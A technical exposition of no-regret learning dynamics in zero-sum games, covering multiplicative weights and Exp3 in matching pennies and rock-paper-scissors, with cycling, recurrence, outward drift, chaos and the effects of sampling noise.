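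Two drivers meet at a narrow bridge. A driver who goes while the other stops gains 1. If both go, each loses 10, and a driver who stops gets 0. If they take turns, each earns 1/2 per round on average, while always stopping would earn 0 and always going would earn −4.5, so both have negative regret. But each driver goes half the time, and two drivers who independently went half the time would each expect −2.25. Either would do better to stop, so the average strategies are not an equilibrium.

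What the drivers do reach is a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over *pairs* of actions such that neither player could gain by committing to one fixed action before a pair is drawn, if the other still plays its part of the draw. In symbols, if σ is the distribution and u is a player's payoff, then

average over (a, b) from σ of u(a, b) ≥ average over (a, b) from σ of u(a′, b), for every fixed action a′,

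and likewise for the other player. Let σ be the record of the pairs actually played in T rounds. The left side is then the player's average payoff, the right side is what action a′ would have earned, and the largest difference between them is the regret divided by T. So no-regret players approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria in any game, with no cancellation needed. In a zero-sum game the identity above shows that the two players' separate frequencies in such a distribution form a Nash equilibrium. In other games they need not, because the record of pairs contains the turn-taking and the separate frequencies do not.

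Daskalakis and colleagues study a version of rock-paper-scissors, due to Lloyd Shapley, in which the winner gets 2, the loser gets 1 and both get nothing for a tie. The payoffs add up to 3 except in a tie, and that exception breaks the argument. The only Nash equilibrium gives each action probability 1/3. Daskalakis and colleagues prove, for both full information and bandit feedback, that the average strategies of multiplicative weights players generally move away from this equilibrium. When each player sees the payoff of every action against the other's mixed strategy, both eventually switch between nearly pure strategies, staying with each one longer than the last by a constant factor. If each stay is twice as long as the one before, the latest makes up about half of all the rounds by the time it ends, so the average never settles.

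### What an average leaves out

Averaging is difficult when the strategies are neural networks, as Fiegel and colleagues note. Averaging the weights of two networks does not in general produce a network whose output is the average of their outputs. A player could pick one of its T networks at random at the start of each game, which by linearity amounts to playing the average strategy, but it would have to store all of them. Kozuno and colleagues avoid storing every past strategy by keeping running sums at each decision point the player has visited, but this requires a table of decision points.

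Even where averaging is easy, the players do not play their average strategies. Low regret bounds only their average losses over the whole game. The row player's average loss is at most the value of the game plus its regret divided by T, and at least the value minus the column player's regret divided by T. With the tuned Exp3-IX bound above, it is between 0.41 and 0.59 in matching pennies over 10,000 rounds. The row player's expected loss in a single round may be far outside this range. It is 0.82 at (0.9, 0.9) and 0.18 at (0.9, 0.1). If the row player's strategy swings between 0.1 and 0.9 over long stretches, its average can still be 1/2. A new opponent who arrives during a stretch at 0.9 and knows the strategy can win an average of 0.9 a round until the row player adapts.

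The identity cannot be used to tell these swings from steady play at 1/2, because the terms L(xₜ, yₜ), which depend on both players' strategies in the same round, cancel in its first step.

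## Cycles and outward drift when chance is removed

An Exp3 player's strategy changes because of the average effect of the opponent's play and the noise from seeing one payoff at a time. Replacing each random update with its average value removes the noise and leaves a deterministic rule. When two players use this rule in matching pennies, their strategies still do not converge, so noise alone cannot explain Exp3's behaviour.

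### From Exp3 to the replicator equation

It is easiest to describe each strategy by its log-odds of heads, a = ln(x/(1 − x)) for the row player and b = ln(y/(1 − y)) for the column player. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds 0, a probability of 0.7 has 0.85, and 0.999 has 6.9. Exp3 multiplies each action's weight by exp(−η × estimated loss), so in one round the row player's log-odds change by

−η × (estimated loss of heads − estimated loss of tails).

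The estimates are right on average, and the true expected losses are y for heads and 1 − y for tails. The average change in a is therefore −η(2y − 1). The column player wins x on average with heads and 1 − x with tails, so the average change in b is η(2x − 1). Without the noise, the rule is

new a = a − η(2y − 1),  new b = b + η(2x − 1).

This is multiplicative weights with full-information feedback against the opponent's mixed strategy. If both players start at the equilibrium x = y = 1/2, neither player's strategy changes. Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021), in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, contrast this with players who sample their actions, whose strategies leave the equilibrium even if they start there. Under the deterministic rule, strategies change only if they start away from equilibrium, for instance at (0.7, 0.5).

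When η is small, the strategies change little from one round to the next, and we can treat time as continuous. Let s be η times the number of rounds played. Then da/ds = 1 − 2y and db/ds = 2x − 1. Since a = ln x − ln(1 − x), a small change dx changes a by dx/x + dx/(1 − x) = dx/(x(1 − x)). Hence

dx/ds = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y),  dy/ds = y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

These are the replicator equations for matching pennies. Biologists use the replicator equation to model natural selection, with each probability representing a type's share of a population. An action's probability grows at a relative rate equal to its payoff minus the player's average payoff. Here the row player's probability of heads grows at the relative rate (1 − x)(1 − 2y), which is the player's average loss, xy + (1 − x)(1 − y), minus the loss from heads, y.

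### The quantity that stays constant

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. From an equilibrium strategy P* to a strategy P it is the sum over actions of P*ᵢ ln(P*ᵢ/Pᵢ), which is zero when P = P* and grows without limit as P stops using an action that P* uses. Adding the two players' divergences from (1/2, 1/2) in matching pennies gives

D = −½ ln[16 x(1 − x) y(1 − y)].

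Under the replicator equations, ln[x(1 − x)] changes at the rate (1 − 2x)(1 − 2y), and ln[y(1 − y)] changes at the rate (1 − 2y)(2x − 1). The two rates cancel, so D and the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stay constant.

The same thing happens in any zero-sum matrix game with an interior equilibrium (P*, Q*). Recall that M(P, Q) is the row player's expected loss. The log of the row player's probability of action i changes at the rate M(P, Q) minus the loss from action i. Averaging over P*, we find that the row player's KL divergence changes at the rate M(P*, Q) − M(P, Q). The column player's changes at the rate M(P, Q) − M(P, Q*). Their sum is

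dD/ds = M(P*, Q) − M(P, Q*).

At an interior equilibrium the column player uses every column, so every column must do equally well against P*, and M(P*, Q) equals the value of the game for every Q. Likewise, M(P, Q*) equals the value for every P, so the difference between the two is zero. If the equilibrium is not interior, M(P*, Q) is at most the value and M(P, Q*) is at least the value, so D can fall.

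From (0.7, 0.5), the players stay on the closed curve where x(1 − x)y(1 − y) = 0.21 × 0.25 = 0.0525. Their strategies move to (0.5, 0.7), (0.3, 0.5), (0.5, 0.3) and back to (0.7, 0.5), the same four points as in the repeating cycle used earlier to distinguish average-iterate from last-iterate convergence. The duality gap is 0.2 at those four points and about 0.29 halfway between them, at points such as (0.64, 0.64), where both players are 0.144 from 1/2.

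One lap takes about 13 units of s, or 13/η rounds. For a game of 10,000 rounds, the regret bound recommends η of about 0.0083, so a lap would take roughly 1,600 rounds and the game would contain about six laps. The variable a returns to its starting value after a complete lap, so 1 − 2y averages exactly zero over the lap, and so does 1 − 2x. The average strategies therefore converge to the equilibrium, while the strategies themselves stay at a fixed KL divergence from it.

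In *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System*, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) compare such players to a mass on a spring. The mass's position and momentum trade off against each other while its energy stays fixed. In matching pennies, the two players' strategies trade off in the same way while D stays fixed. Bailey and Piliouras credit Josef Hofbauer with the connection for replicator dynamics and extend it to other learning rules and to networks of players.

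### Recurrence in larger games

In matching pennies, the conserved quantity confines each orbit to a one-dimensional curve, so every orbit closes. With more actions, orbits have more dimensions to move in and need not close. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) describes simulations in which the replicator equations were chaotic in zero-sum variants of rock-paper-scissors. The equations still have a weaker property, Poincaré recurrence, which means that from almost every starting point the path returns arbitrarily close to where it started, infinitely often. Such a path cannot converge unless it stays at its starting point.

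*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves recurrence for every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium. The paper works in continuous time with a family of learning rules called "follow the regularised leader". Each player adds up the past payoffs of each action, then chooses the mixed strategy that maximises expected total payoff minus a penalty. This penalty, or regulariser, is part of the learning rule and does not change the game's payoffs. When the penalty is the sum of xᵢ ln xᵢ, where xᵢ is the probability of playing action i, the rule is multiplicative weights.

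The motion preserves volume when it is described by the differences between the total payoffs of each player's actions, which in matching pennies are the log-odds a and b. A player's payoffs depend on what the opponent does and not on its own mixture, so the speed of each difference does not depend on that difference. In matching pennies, da/ds depends only on b, and db/ds only on a. Liouville's formula relates the growth of a moving region to how each coordinate's speed varies with that coordinate. It implies here that a patch of starting points may bend and stretch, but its total volume stays the same. The patch therefore cannot shrink to a point, as it would if nearby paths all converged to the equilibrium.

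Constant volume alone is not enough, because the patch could drift off to infinity. The paths must also stay bounded. Mertikopoulos and colleagues find a conserved quantity for each choice of regularisers, which for multiplicative weights is D plus a constant. They show that the payoff differences stay bounded as long as this quantity is fixed.

Henri Poincaré's theorem from 1890 then implies that part of any small patch must return to the patch. Suppose we record the patch's position at regular intervals. The images all have the same volume and lie inside one bounded region, so two of them must overlap. If we run time backwards from the overlap until the earlier image is back at the original patch, the later image still overlaps it, so part of the patch has returned.

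The result holds for a wide class of learning rules. The regulariser need only be continuous, strictly convex and smooth inside each face of the strategy space, and the two players may use different ones. Another common choice is the squared length of the strategy vector, which gives a rule closer to gradient descent. Under this rule, a player may drop an action altogether and pick it up again later. Recurrence also extends to rescaled payoffs and to networks of zero-sum games, provided there is an interior equilibrium. Without one, a two-player zero-sum game is not fully recurrent, but the strategies approach the smallest face of the strategy space that contains all the equilibria and then keep moving within it.

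Mertikopoulos and colleagues also show that a player using one of these continuous rules has average regret of at most Ω/t at time t against any opponent, where Ω is the difference between the regulariser's largest and smallest values. For multiplicative weights with two actions, Ω is ln 2. Total regret therefore never exceeds Ω, a much better guarantee than the discrete rule's √T bound, but the players still cycle forever.

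### Finite steps move outwards

Real players update in rounds. Each update moves (a, b) in a straight line in the direction the continuous orbit was heading at the start of the round. The orbit curves inwards, so the step ends slightly outside it, on a larger orbit. The next step starts there and ends on a larger orbit still. This happens for every η above zero, and because every step moves outwards, the errors do not cancel over a lap.

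Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that, when there is an interior equilibrium, the KL divergence from equilibrium never decreases and play moves towards the boundary of the strategy space, where some action has probability zero. Cheung independently proved the same for multiplicative weights in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*.

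The calculation is short. Let ℓᵢ be the expected loss of row i against Q. The row player's new probabilities are Pᵢ exp(−ηℓᵢ)/Z, where Z = Σᵢ Pᵢ exp(−ηℓᵢ). Its KL divergence from P* changes by

Σᵢ P*ᵢ ln(old Pᵢ/new Pᵢ) = ηM(P*, Q) + ln Z.

The column player's term changes by −ηM(P, Q*) + ln Z′, where Z′ = Σⱼ Qⱼ exp(ηgⱼ) and gⱼ is the expected win of column j against P. For an interior equilibrium, M(P*, Q) and M(P, Q*) are equal as before, so D changes by ln Z + ln Z′. The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality ln Z is at least −ηM(P, Q) and ln Z′ is at least ηM(P, Q). The sum is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if each player's actions all do equally well, which in the interior means the players are at an equilibrium.

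Expanding the logarithms shows how large the gain is. The terms in η cancel between the two players, leaving

gain in D ≈ (η²/2) × (variance of the row player's losses + variance of the column player's wins),

where the variances are taken over each player's own mixed strategy. In matching pennies they are x(1 − x)(2y − 1)² and y(1 − y)(2x − 1)².

At (0.7, 0.5) with η = 0.5, the row player is indifferent, so its variance is 0. The column player's variance is 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04, so the predicted gain in D is 0.125 × 0.04 = 0.005. After the step, x is still 0.7, and b has risen from 0 to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which moves y to 0.550. D rises from 0.0872 to 0.0922, a gain of 0.00499.

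That is a small gain, but it recurs every round. If the players carry on with η = 0.5, a lap takes 28 rounds:

| Rounds played | x | y | Duality gap | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.087 |
| 7 | 0.484 | 0.736 | 0.252 | 0.127 |
| 14 | 0.225 | 0.473 | 0.302 | 0.181 |
| 21 | 0.526 | 0.186 | 0.340 | 0.252 |
| 28 | 0.851 | 0.502 | 0.353 | 0.340 |

The row player's widest swing has grown from 0.70 to 0.85 in one lap. Smaller steps slow the drift without stopping it. Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies the distance from it by about 1 + η²/8, and a lap takes about 4π/η rounds, so a lap multiplies the distance by about exp(πη/2). This factor is 2.2 for η = 0.5 and 1.013 for η = 0.0083, the rate tuned for 10,000 rounds. At the smaller rate, the widest swing for players who start at (0.7, 0.5) would grow only to about 0.71 over those rounds. The drift becomes large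 when players keep a fixed rate far beyond the horizon they tuned it for.

### What happens near the boundary

Cheung's theorem says that unless the players start at an equilibrium, for any δ > 0 there is a time after which, in every round, at least one action has probability below δ. The proof is by contradiction. If D stayed below some bound, the strategies would remain in a closed region that contains no equilibria and no boundary points. There the variances have a positive minimum, so D would rise by at least a fixed amount every round and eventually exceed the bound. The theorem also holds when the players use different learning rates, up to 1/4, if we divide each player's KL divergence by that player's rate before adding. It also applies to networks of zero-sum games.

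The action with a tiny probability need not always be the same one. Cheung shows that if the game has a unique equilibrium, which is interior, and the learning rates are small enough, then at least two action probabilities fall below every positive threshold infinitely often and also recover above a fixed level infinitely often. For matching pennies, his conditions require learning rates below 1/14 and give a recovery level of 1/14. An action cannot stay rare forever because the players would then in effect be playing the game without it, which has a different value. Each player's regret is low, so their average payoffs must stay close to the value of the full game.

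We can estimate the drift in matching pennies. Once both players are close to pure strategies, their log-odds a and b each change by nearly η per round, and the path of (a, b) is a diamond on which R = |a| + |b| is nearly constant. The variances are negligible except when one player crosses from heads to tails or back. Each crossing adds about η/2 to D, which adds η to R. A lap has four crossings and takes about 4R/η rounds, so R grows by about η²/R per round, and R ≈ η√(2t) after t rounds.

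The drift therefore slows down but never stops, and the players spend more and more of their time playing almost pure strategies. A player whose probability of heads has fallen to 0.001 needs at least 6.9/η rounds to get back to 1/2, because its log-odds can change by at most η per round. With η = 0.01, that is about 690 rounds, during which an opponent who knew its strategy could beat it almost every time.

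The averages still converge in matching pennies. Adding up the updates over T rounds gives

change in a = −2ηT(ȳ − 1/2),  change in b = 2ηT(x̄ − 1/2),

so the duality gap of the average strategies is exactly the sum of the absolute changes in a and b, divided by 2ηT. After the 28 rounds in the table it is 0.032, against 0.353 for the current strategies. With R growing like η√(2t), it is at most about 1/√(2T) in the long run, whatever the value of η. The usual regret analysis guarantees less for a fixed rate, since its bound on regret per round levels off at a multiple of η. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* proves that the averages converge to the exact equilibrium with fixed learning rates for gradient descent in games with two actions per player.

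### Learning rates that fall as 1/√t

If the learning rate falls as ηₜ = c/√t, the sum of the squared rates after t rounds is c²(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t), which grows without bound, roughly as c² ln t. Whether this is enough to keep pushing play outwards depends on how the player applies the rate.

If both players scale each round's payoffs by that round's rate and add the result to the log-odds, the Jensen argument holds in every round separately, so D still never falls. If D stayed bounded, the variances would have a positive minimum, and the total gain would be at least a multiple of the sum of ηₜ², which is infinite. So D must grow without limit for any c. The growth is slow, because near the equilibrium the distance grows like t^(c²/8). With c = 0.589, the value √(ln 2/2) from the falling-rate version of Exp3, the exponent is 0.043, and the number of rounds must grow almost nine-million-fold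 for the distance to double. If the rates fell faster, for example as t^(−3/4), the sum of squares would be finite, D would approach a limit above zero, and the players would circle at a fixed distance.

The falling-rate version of Exp3 also rescales all past payoffs in each round, which pulls strategies back towards uniform play, the equilibrium of matching pennies. In round t, this pull multiplies the log-odds by about 1 − 1/(2t), while the outward drift multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about 1 + c²/(8t). The pull is stronger whenever c is below 2. With c = 0.589, the distance near the equilibrium falls roughly as t^(−0.46).

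Without chance, this version of the rule spirals inwards in matching pennies, even though the sum of its squared rates diverges. Sampling noise, whose effect also shrinks only as 1/t, disrupts this inward spiral. The 2018 paper by Bailey and Piliouras extends the outward drift result to decreasing rates, and Cheung describes the permitted sequences as "mildly decreasing". The calculation above shows why rules that rescale the past need some such condition.

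### Expanding areas and chaos

Cheung and Piliouras approach the finite-step rule through volume instead of KL divergence. Take a small patch of starting points in the plane of log-odds. Over one round, a small difference db between two points changes their difference in a by −2ηy(1 − y) db, and a small difference da changes their difference in b by 2ηx(1 − x) da. The determinant of this transformation gives the factor by which the patch's area grows:

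1 + 4η² x(1 − x) y(1 − y).

In continuous time, the factor by which a patch's size is multiplied was exactly 1. With finite steps it always exceeds 1, and at the equilibrium it is 1 + η²/4. Every patch therefore grows, and runs that started almost identically drift apart. For a general zero-sum game, the η² term is the variance of what remains of the payoff after subtracting each row's average and each column's average. This variance is zero only in games where each matrix entry is the sum of a number for its row and a number for its column. Such games are called trivial, because neither player's best action depends on what the other does.

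They call the resulting sensitivity Lyapunov chaos. They measure it by the Lyapunov time, the number of rounds before a tiny difference between two starting points can double, and show that it is at most of order 1/η². In a plot of matching pennies with η = 0.1, a small square of starting points around the equilibrium expands into a whirl over 3,000 rounds. The factor above implies that its area grows about 3.5 times in the first 500 rounds. A square that starts off-centre circles the equilibrium and becomes longer and thinner.

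The paper's abstract describes exponential growth everywhere in the space of payoffs, but the theorem applies only while every action keeps a probability of at least some δ. The guaranteed growth rate is proportional to δ²η². The restriction matters in matching pennies, where the area factor equals 1 + (η²/4) exp(−2D). As play drifts outwards and D rises, the factor falls towards 1. With the estimate R ≈ η√(2t), the product of the factors stays finite, so the area of a small patch away from the equilibrium stops growing exponentially after the early rounds. Predictions can still go wrong later because nearby runs take laps of different lengths and fall out of step.

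Volume growth gives another proof that play approaches the boundary. Payoff totals change by at most a fixed amount per round, so the volume a patch can occupy grows at most as a power of t. But the patch's actual volume grows exponentially as long as it stays in the interior, so part of it must eventually leave. This proof works even without an interior equilibrium. However, it shows only that there are starting points arbitrarily close to any given one from which play leaves the interior, whereas the KL argument covers every starting point except an equilibrium.

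The volume argument is also weaker for falling rates. If ηₜ = c/√t, it requires c to exceed 8/δ in matching pennies. Since δ is below 1/2, c must be more than 16, far above the 0.589 of the regret-tuned rule. The KL argument works for any c when players scale each round separately.

The "extremism" theorem in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2020) shows that both players can become nearly pure at once. Arbitrarily close to any strategy pair, including the equilibrium, there are starting points that lead to a round in which each player gives one action a probability of at least 1 − δ. Once one player is nearly pure, it stays that way long enough for the other to concentrate on a single reply. The theorem requires that no two entries in the same row or column of the matrix are equal and that no 2 × 2 block is trivial.

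Matching pennies meets both conditions. Rock-paper-scissors fails the condition on blocks because, if both players can choose only rock or paper, paper is better than rock by exactly 1 whatever the opponent does. The volume theorem still applies to rock-paper-scissors, since the full matrix is not trivial, and Cheung and Piliouras separately prove a similar extremism result for the game. Their 2019 paper also treats versions in which the winner gains a different amount from what the loser loses, so the game is no longer zero-sum. If the loser loses half of what the winner gains, starting points arbitrarily close to the equilibrium lead to a round in which some action has probability below 0.025, compared with 1/3 at equilibrium.

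The extremism theorem applies only to unrealistically small learning rates. For matching pennies with δ = 0.1, it requires η to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, and at that rate a single lap would take more than 10¹⁷ rounds. The drift calculation implies that play becomes nearly pure at ordinary rates too, so the bound is this small because of how the theorem is proved.

The 2020 paper cautions against inferring instability from volume, because growth in the log-odds need not mean that the strategies themselves are moving apart. Log-odds of 10 and 20 are far apart, but they correspond to probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.999999998, and two players at those points would behave alike for thousands of rounds.

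## How sampled actions push play away from equilibrium

Exp3 has two sources of randomness. The opponent's action is drawn from its mixed strategy, and the player sees the payoff of only the action it drew from its own. The deterministic rule has neither. Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras include only the first, which isolates how far the opponent's random draws alone push play away from equilibrium.

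### Multiplicative weights against a sampled opponent

In the model of Bailey and colleagues, both players run multiplicative weights with fixed learning rates and full-information feedback against the sampled action. In matching pennies the log-odds of heads then change by a fixed amount in every round:

- a falls by η if the column player shows heads and rises by η if it shows tails;
- b rises by η if the row player shows heads and falls by η if it shows tails.

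The average change in a is −η(2y − 1), the same as under the deterministic rule. At the equilibrium this average is zero, so the deterministic rule stays there. The sampled rule leaves because each round changes a by either +η or −η. With η = 0.5, one round moves each player's probability from 0.5 to either 0.378 or 0.622, and D, the summed KL divergence from equilibrium, rises from 0 to 0.062 whichever actions are sampled.

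If the players start at the equilibrium, a/η and b/η are always whole numbers, and each goes up or down by one every round, with odds that depend only on the current pair. The pair is therefore a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. Bailey and colleagues first show that the chain is irreducible, meaning that it can get from any reachable state to any other. This is easy to check in matching pennies, where a round in which both players show tails exactly undoes one in which both show heads. For larger games, they assume an interior equilibrium whose probabilities are rational with common denominator k. After any round, the draws in the next k − 1 rounds may happen to complete the equilibrium proportions. Over these k rounds all of a player's actions earn the same total, so the strategies return to where they were before the k rounds began.

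The distance from equilibrium, D, grows on average. D is a convex function of the log-odds, so by Jensen's inequality its average after a random step is at least its value after the average step. The average step is the deterministic update, which never decreases D. At the equilibrium, the deterministic update leaves D unchanged, so the whole average increase comes from the gap in Jensen's inequality.

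From this they derive that once play has left a closed region inside the strategy space, the expected time until it returns is infinite. Play may still return. A gambler betting a penny at a time on a fair coin will get back to even with probability 1, yet the average wait is infinite because a few waits are enormously long. Suppose the expected return time were finite, starting from a point where D is larger than anywhere in the region. Since D never falls on average and changes by a bounded amount per round, its average on return would be at least its starting value. But D is smaller than that everywhere in the region, so the expected return time cannot be finite.

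In an irreducible chain, the long-run share of rounds spent in each state is one over that state's expected return time. Here the expected return times are infinite, so each share is zero. With rational payoffs, any closed region in the interior of the strategy space contains only finitely many states, so the share of rounds spent in that region tends to zero with probability 1.

That puts play near the boundary, where at least one action is rare. For two players using multiplicative weights, Bailey and colleagues show that both end up playing nearly pure strategies in almost every round. They extend the chain to the boundary and look for its stationary distributions, those that another round of play leaves unchanged. No such distribution can give weight to the interior, since play leaves it. The same is true of the inside of an edge. If the column player always shows heads, for instance,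 the row player does better with tails and moves towards it. Every stationary distribution must therefore put all its weight on the corners. The theorem holds when the learning rates are small enough and no row or column of the matrix has a repeated entry, as in matching pennies.

At each corner of matching pennies, one player loses almost every round. Because both players keep the probability of every action above zero, the losing player eventually switches, and play leaves the corner.

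Heat maps of the game in the same paper show this. The axes are the players' probabilities of heads, and the shading of each cell gives the probability that play is there. This probability starts at the centre, spreads out and collects in the four corners. A single run of 3,000 rounds from (0.5, 0.5) quickly reaches the boundary and then moves along it, mostly clockwise. The learning rate of 0.1, with payoffs of +1 and −1, corresponds to η of about 0.2 on the scale used here. A player's probability of heads takes about six rounds to cross from 0.375 to 0.625. Between crossings, the strategies stay within 0.1 of a corner for long stretches.

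Bailey and colleagues suspect that staying near a corner of the strategy space lowers a player's regret. Such a player hardly changes its strategy from round to round, and a standard bound on the regret of multiplicative weights sums only these changes. In 90 random games with 10, 20 or 40 actions per player and 20,000 rounds each, they fitted the growth of regret as a power of the number of rounds and found exponents between 0.33 and 0.73, although the learning rate was fixed. Regret per round can therefore shrink even when play is nearly pure in almost every round.

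### How large the push is under bandit feedback

The 2021 theorems assume full information about the sampled action, which Exp3 players do not have. The effect of this missing information is visible after one round of play starting at the equilibrium.

The row player's share of D is −½ ln[4x(1 − x)]. As a function of the log-odds a, it has slope x − 1/2 and curvature x(1 − x). So its average change in one round is roughly the slope times the average change in a, plus half the curvature times the average *squared* change in a. The column player's share behaves in the same way. The two slope terms cancel, for the same reason that continuous play keeps D constant, which leaves

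average gain in D ≈ ½x(1 − x) × mean of (change in a)² + ½y(1 − y) × mean of (change in b)².

With full information on the sampled action, the squared change is always η², so each player contributes ½ × ¼ × η² = η²/8 at the equilibrium.

An Exp3 player that uses losses and no explicit exploration makes no update in the half of the rounds where its loss is zero. In the other half, its estimated loss is 1/0.5 = 2, and its log-odds move by 2η. The mean squared move is ½ × 4η² = 2η², so each player contributes η²/4, twice as much as before. With η = 0.5, the exact averages are 0.031 for the earlier case and 0.060 for this one.

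Away from the centre the difference widens. The row player draws heads and loses with probability xy, which moves a by −η/x, and it draws tails and loses with probability (1 − x)(1 − y), which moves a by η/(1 − x). Hence

mean of (change in a)² = η²[y/x + (1 − y)/(1 − x)].

Importance weighting raises this to about 50η² at x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, from η² under full information. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, find that it grows without limit in every matrix game when an action that can incur a loss becomes rare.

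Under full information, the push away from equilibrium fades near the boundary because the curvature x(1 − x) shrinks there. Under Exp3, the noise grows near the boundary and exactly offsets the shrinking curvature. The row player contributes η²/2 times the probability that the coins differ, and the column player contributes η²/2 times the probability that they match. These probabilities add up to 1, so D increases by η²/2 per round on average, whatever the players' current strategies. The table gives the average gain for each kind of feedback, in multiples of η².

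| x, y | Sees opponent's probabilities | Sees opponent's action | Sees own payoff only (Exp3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.7, 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| 0.9, 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.058 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 0.99, 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0099 | 0.5 |

Near a corner, the first two columns nearly agree because an almost pure opponent's action is usually close to its mixed strategy. The last column is valid when η is much smaller than every action's probability. Once an action's probability falls below about η, a single loss from playing it moves its log-odds so far out that the curvature no longer matters, and the push away from equilibrium also weakens there.

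Over the T rounds of the game, this constant push raises D by η²T/2 on average. With two actions, the learning rate chosen from the regret bound is η = √(ln 2/T), so the average rise is ½ ln 2, or about 0.35, whatever T is. The steps are smaller in a longer game, but the extra rounds offset this on average. Individual runs end up nearer to equilibrium or further from it. At D = 0.35 the duality gap is between 0.35 and 0.54, depending on where the players are in the cycle. Nearly all of the outward movement comes from noise, since the deterministic rule barely drifts outwards over the same T rounds.

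### What the theorems cover

Part of the 2021 argument carries over to Exp3. The Jensen step needs only estimates that are right on average, as the importance-weighted ones are, so D never falls on average under Exp3 either. The infinite return time also carries over, at least in matching pennies. Whenever D is above some level, the expected time until it falls back to that level is infinite. Single jumps of D now have no upper limit, but large jumps are rare in proportion to their size. The average absolute changes in a and b are each exactly η, which is enough for the argument about average return times.

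The chessboard does not carry over to Exp3, because each player's step depends on its current probability and steps in opposite directions no longer cancel. With η = 0.5, a row player that starts at the equilibrium and loses once with heads and then once with tails ends at x = 0.42, not 0.5. The proof that play is nearly pure in almost every round relies on a countable set of states and an irreducible chain, so it does not apply to Exp3 as it stands.

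With a fixed learning rate η, two Exp3 players do not converge to the equilibrium of matching pennies, (1/2, 1/2), in any run. Exactly one player loses 1 in each round, and that player's log-odds move by η/p, where p is the probability of the action they played. This move is at least η, but convergence would require the moves to shrink to zero.

*Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) proves a theorem that does include bandit feedback. It covers the "follow the regularised leader" family in games with any number of players, and for the bandit case it uses importance weighting with a share of uniform exploration. The paper calls an equilibrium stable if play that starts close enough to it stays close with as high a probability as one likes. It shows that an equilibrium in which some player randomises is never both stable and attracting, for any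 sequence of learning rates. The proof resembles the argument about steps just given. If play stayed within a tiny neighbourhood of the equilibrium, the estimated payoffs of any two equilibrium actions would have to be almost equal in every round, but with positive probability they differ by a fixed amount.

One jump in one round is enough to violate stability, and the theorem does not cover what happens afterwards. It does not rule out that, with shrinking learning rates, play leaves the neighbourhood early and settles later. It also does not show that play moves toward the boundary.

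According to *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023), the mixtures of a given set of pure strategies are stable and attracting, even under bandit feedback, exactly when the set is closed under better replies, meaning that no player can do at least as well by stepping outside it. In matching pennies, for each corner and each edge, some player has a reason to leave, so the only closed set is the whole game and no part of the boundary can hold the players permanently. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) reports a gap in that proof, in the step that should establish convergence from a whole neighbourhood of starting points, and proves an equivalence of the same form for its own model.

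That model runs in continuous time. Each player adds up its payoffs while Brownian motion adds random shocks to the totals. In any game and at any level of noise, each player comes within any chosen distance of a pure strategy in finite time, and does so again infinitely often. Cauvin and colleagues conclude that the only possible limits are equilibria in pure strategies. Matching pennies has none, so play there cannot converge. In zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, they also find that the average distance from equilibrium grows without limit and that the expected time to return to the interior is infinite. Individual paths still need not tend to the boundary. Like Brownian motion, they can wander ever further but keep coming back.

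The model assumes that the noise is bounded and does not vanish anywhere, but sampling actions can break both assumptions. The variance of Exp3's noise grows like 1/p as an action's probability p shrinks, so the noise is not bounded. The noise from sampling the opponent's action nearly vanishes when the opponent's strategy is almost pure. The results therefore apply to games in which outside disturbances blur the payoffs, and they suggest what to expect from Exp3.

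Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty*, use a simpler example to show why zero-sum games are so vulnerable to noise. Two players each choose a real number, and one wins the product of the two numbers while the other loses it. If each follows the gradient of its own payoff, the pair of numbers circles the equilibrium at (0, 0) at a constant distance. With independent shocks of size σ, the squared distance grows on average by 2σ² per unit of time, because the circling does not pull play back toward equilibrium to offset the noise. The paper also proves that in such games regularised learning, played in separate rounds with a constant learning rate, drifts to infinity on average. That theorem assumes bounded noise variance and an unlimited range of actions, so it does not cover Exp3 in a matrix game, where probabilities stay between 0 and 1.

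A matrix game lacks the pull towards equilibrium found in "strongly monotone" games, where the players' own incentives draw them back more strongly the further away they are. In those games, the same noise leaves play hovering around the equilibrium, at a distance that shrinks as the learning rate does.

### The exploration floor

The original Exp3 keeps every action's probability at or above γ/K, but this floor need not hold the players near the centre. In matching pennies with the tuning of Auer and colleagues for 10,000 rounds, γ is about 0.009, so each player's probability of heads stays between 0.0045 and 0.9955. The duality gap can still reach 0.991.

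The floor does remove the worst of the noise, since no single round can change the logarithm of a weight by more than 1, but it does not pull the weights inwards. Let x̃ and ỹ be the probabilities that the weights alone would give. The strategies actually played satisfy

x − 1/2 = (1 − γ)(x̃ − 1/2),  y − 1/2 = (1 − γ)(ỹ − 1/2).

Every deviation is smaller by the factor 1 − γ, and so is the average change in each player's log-weights. The players therefore circle about 1% more slowly, but the two slope terms in the average gain of D still cancel when D is computed from x̃ and ỹ. The noise still makes D grow on average. The weights have no floor, so x̃ may fall to one in a million while x stays at 0.0045. In that case, x cannot move far from its floor until x̃ has recovered.

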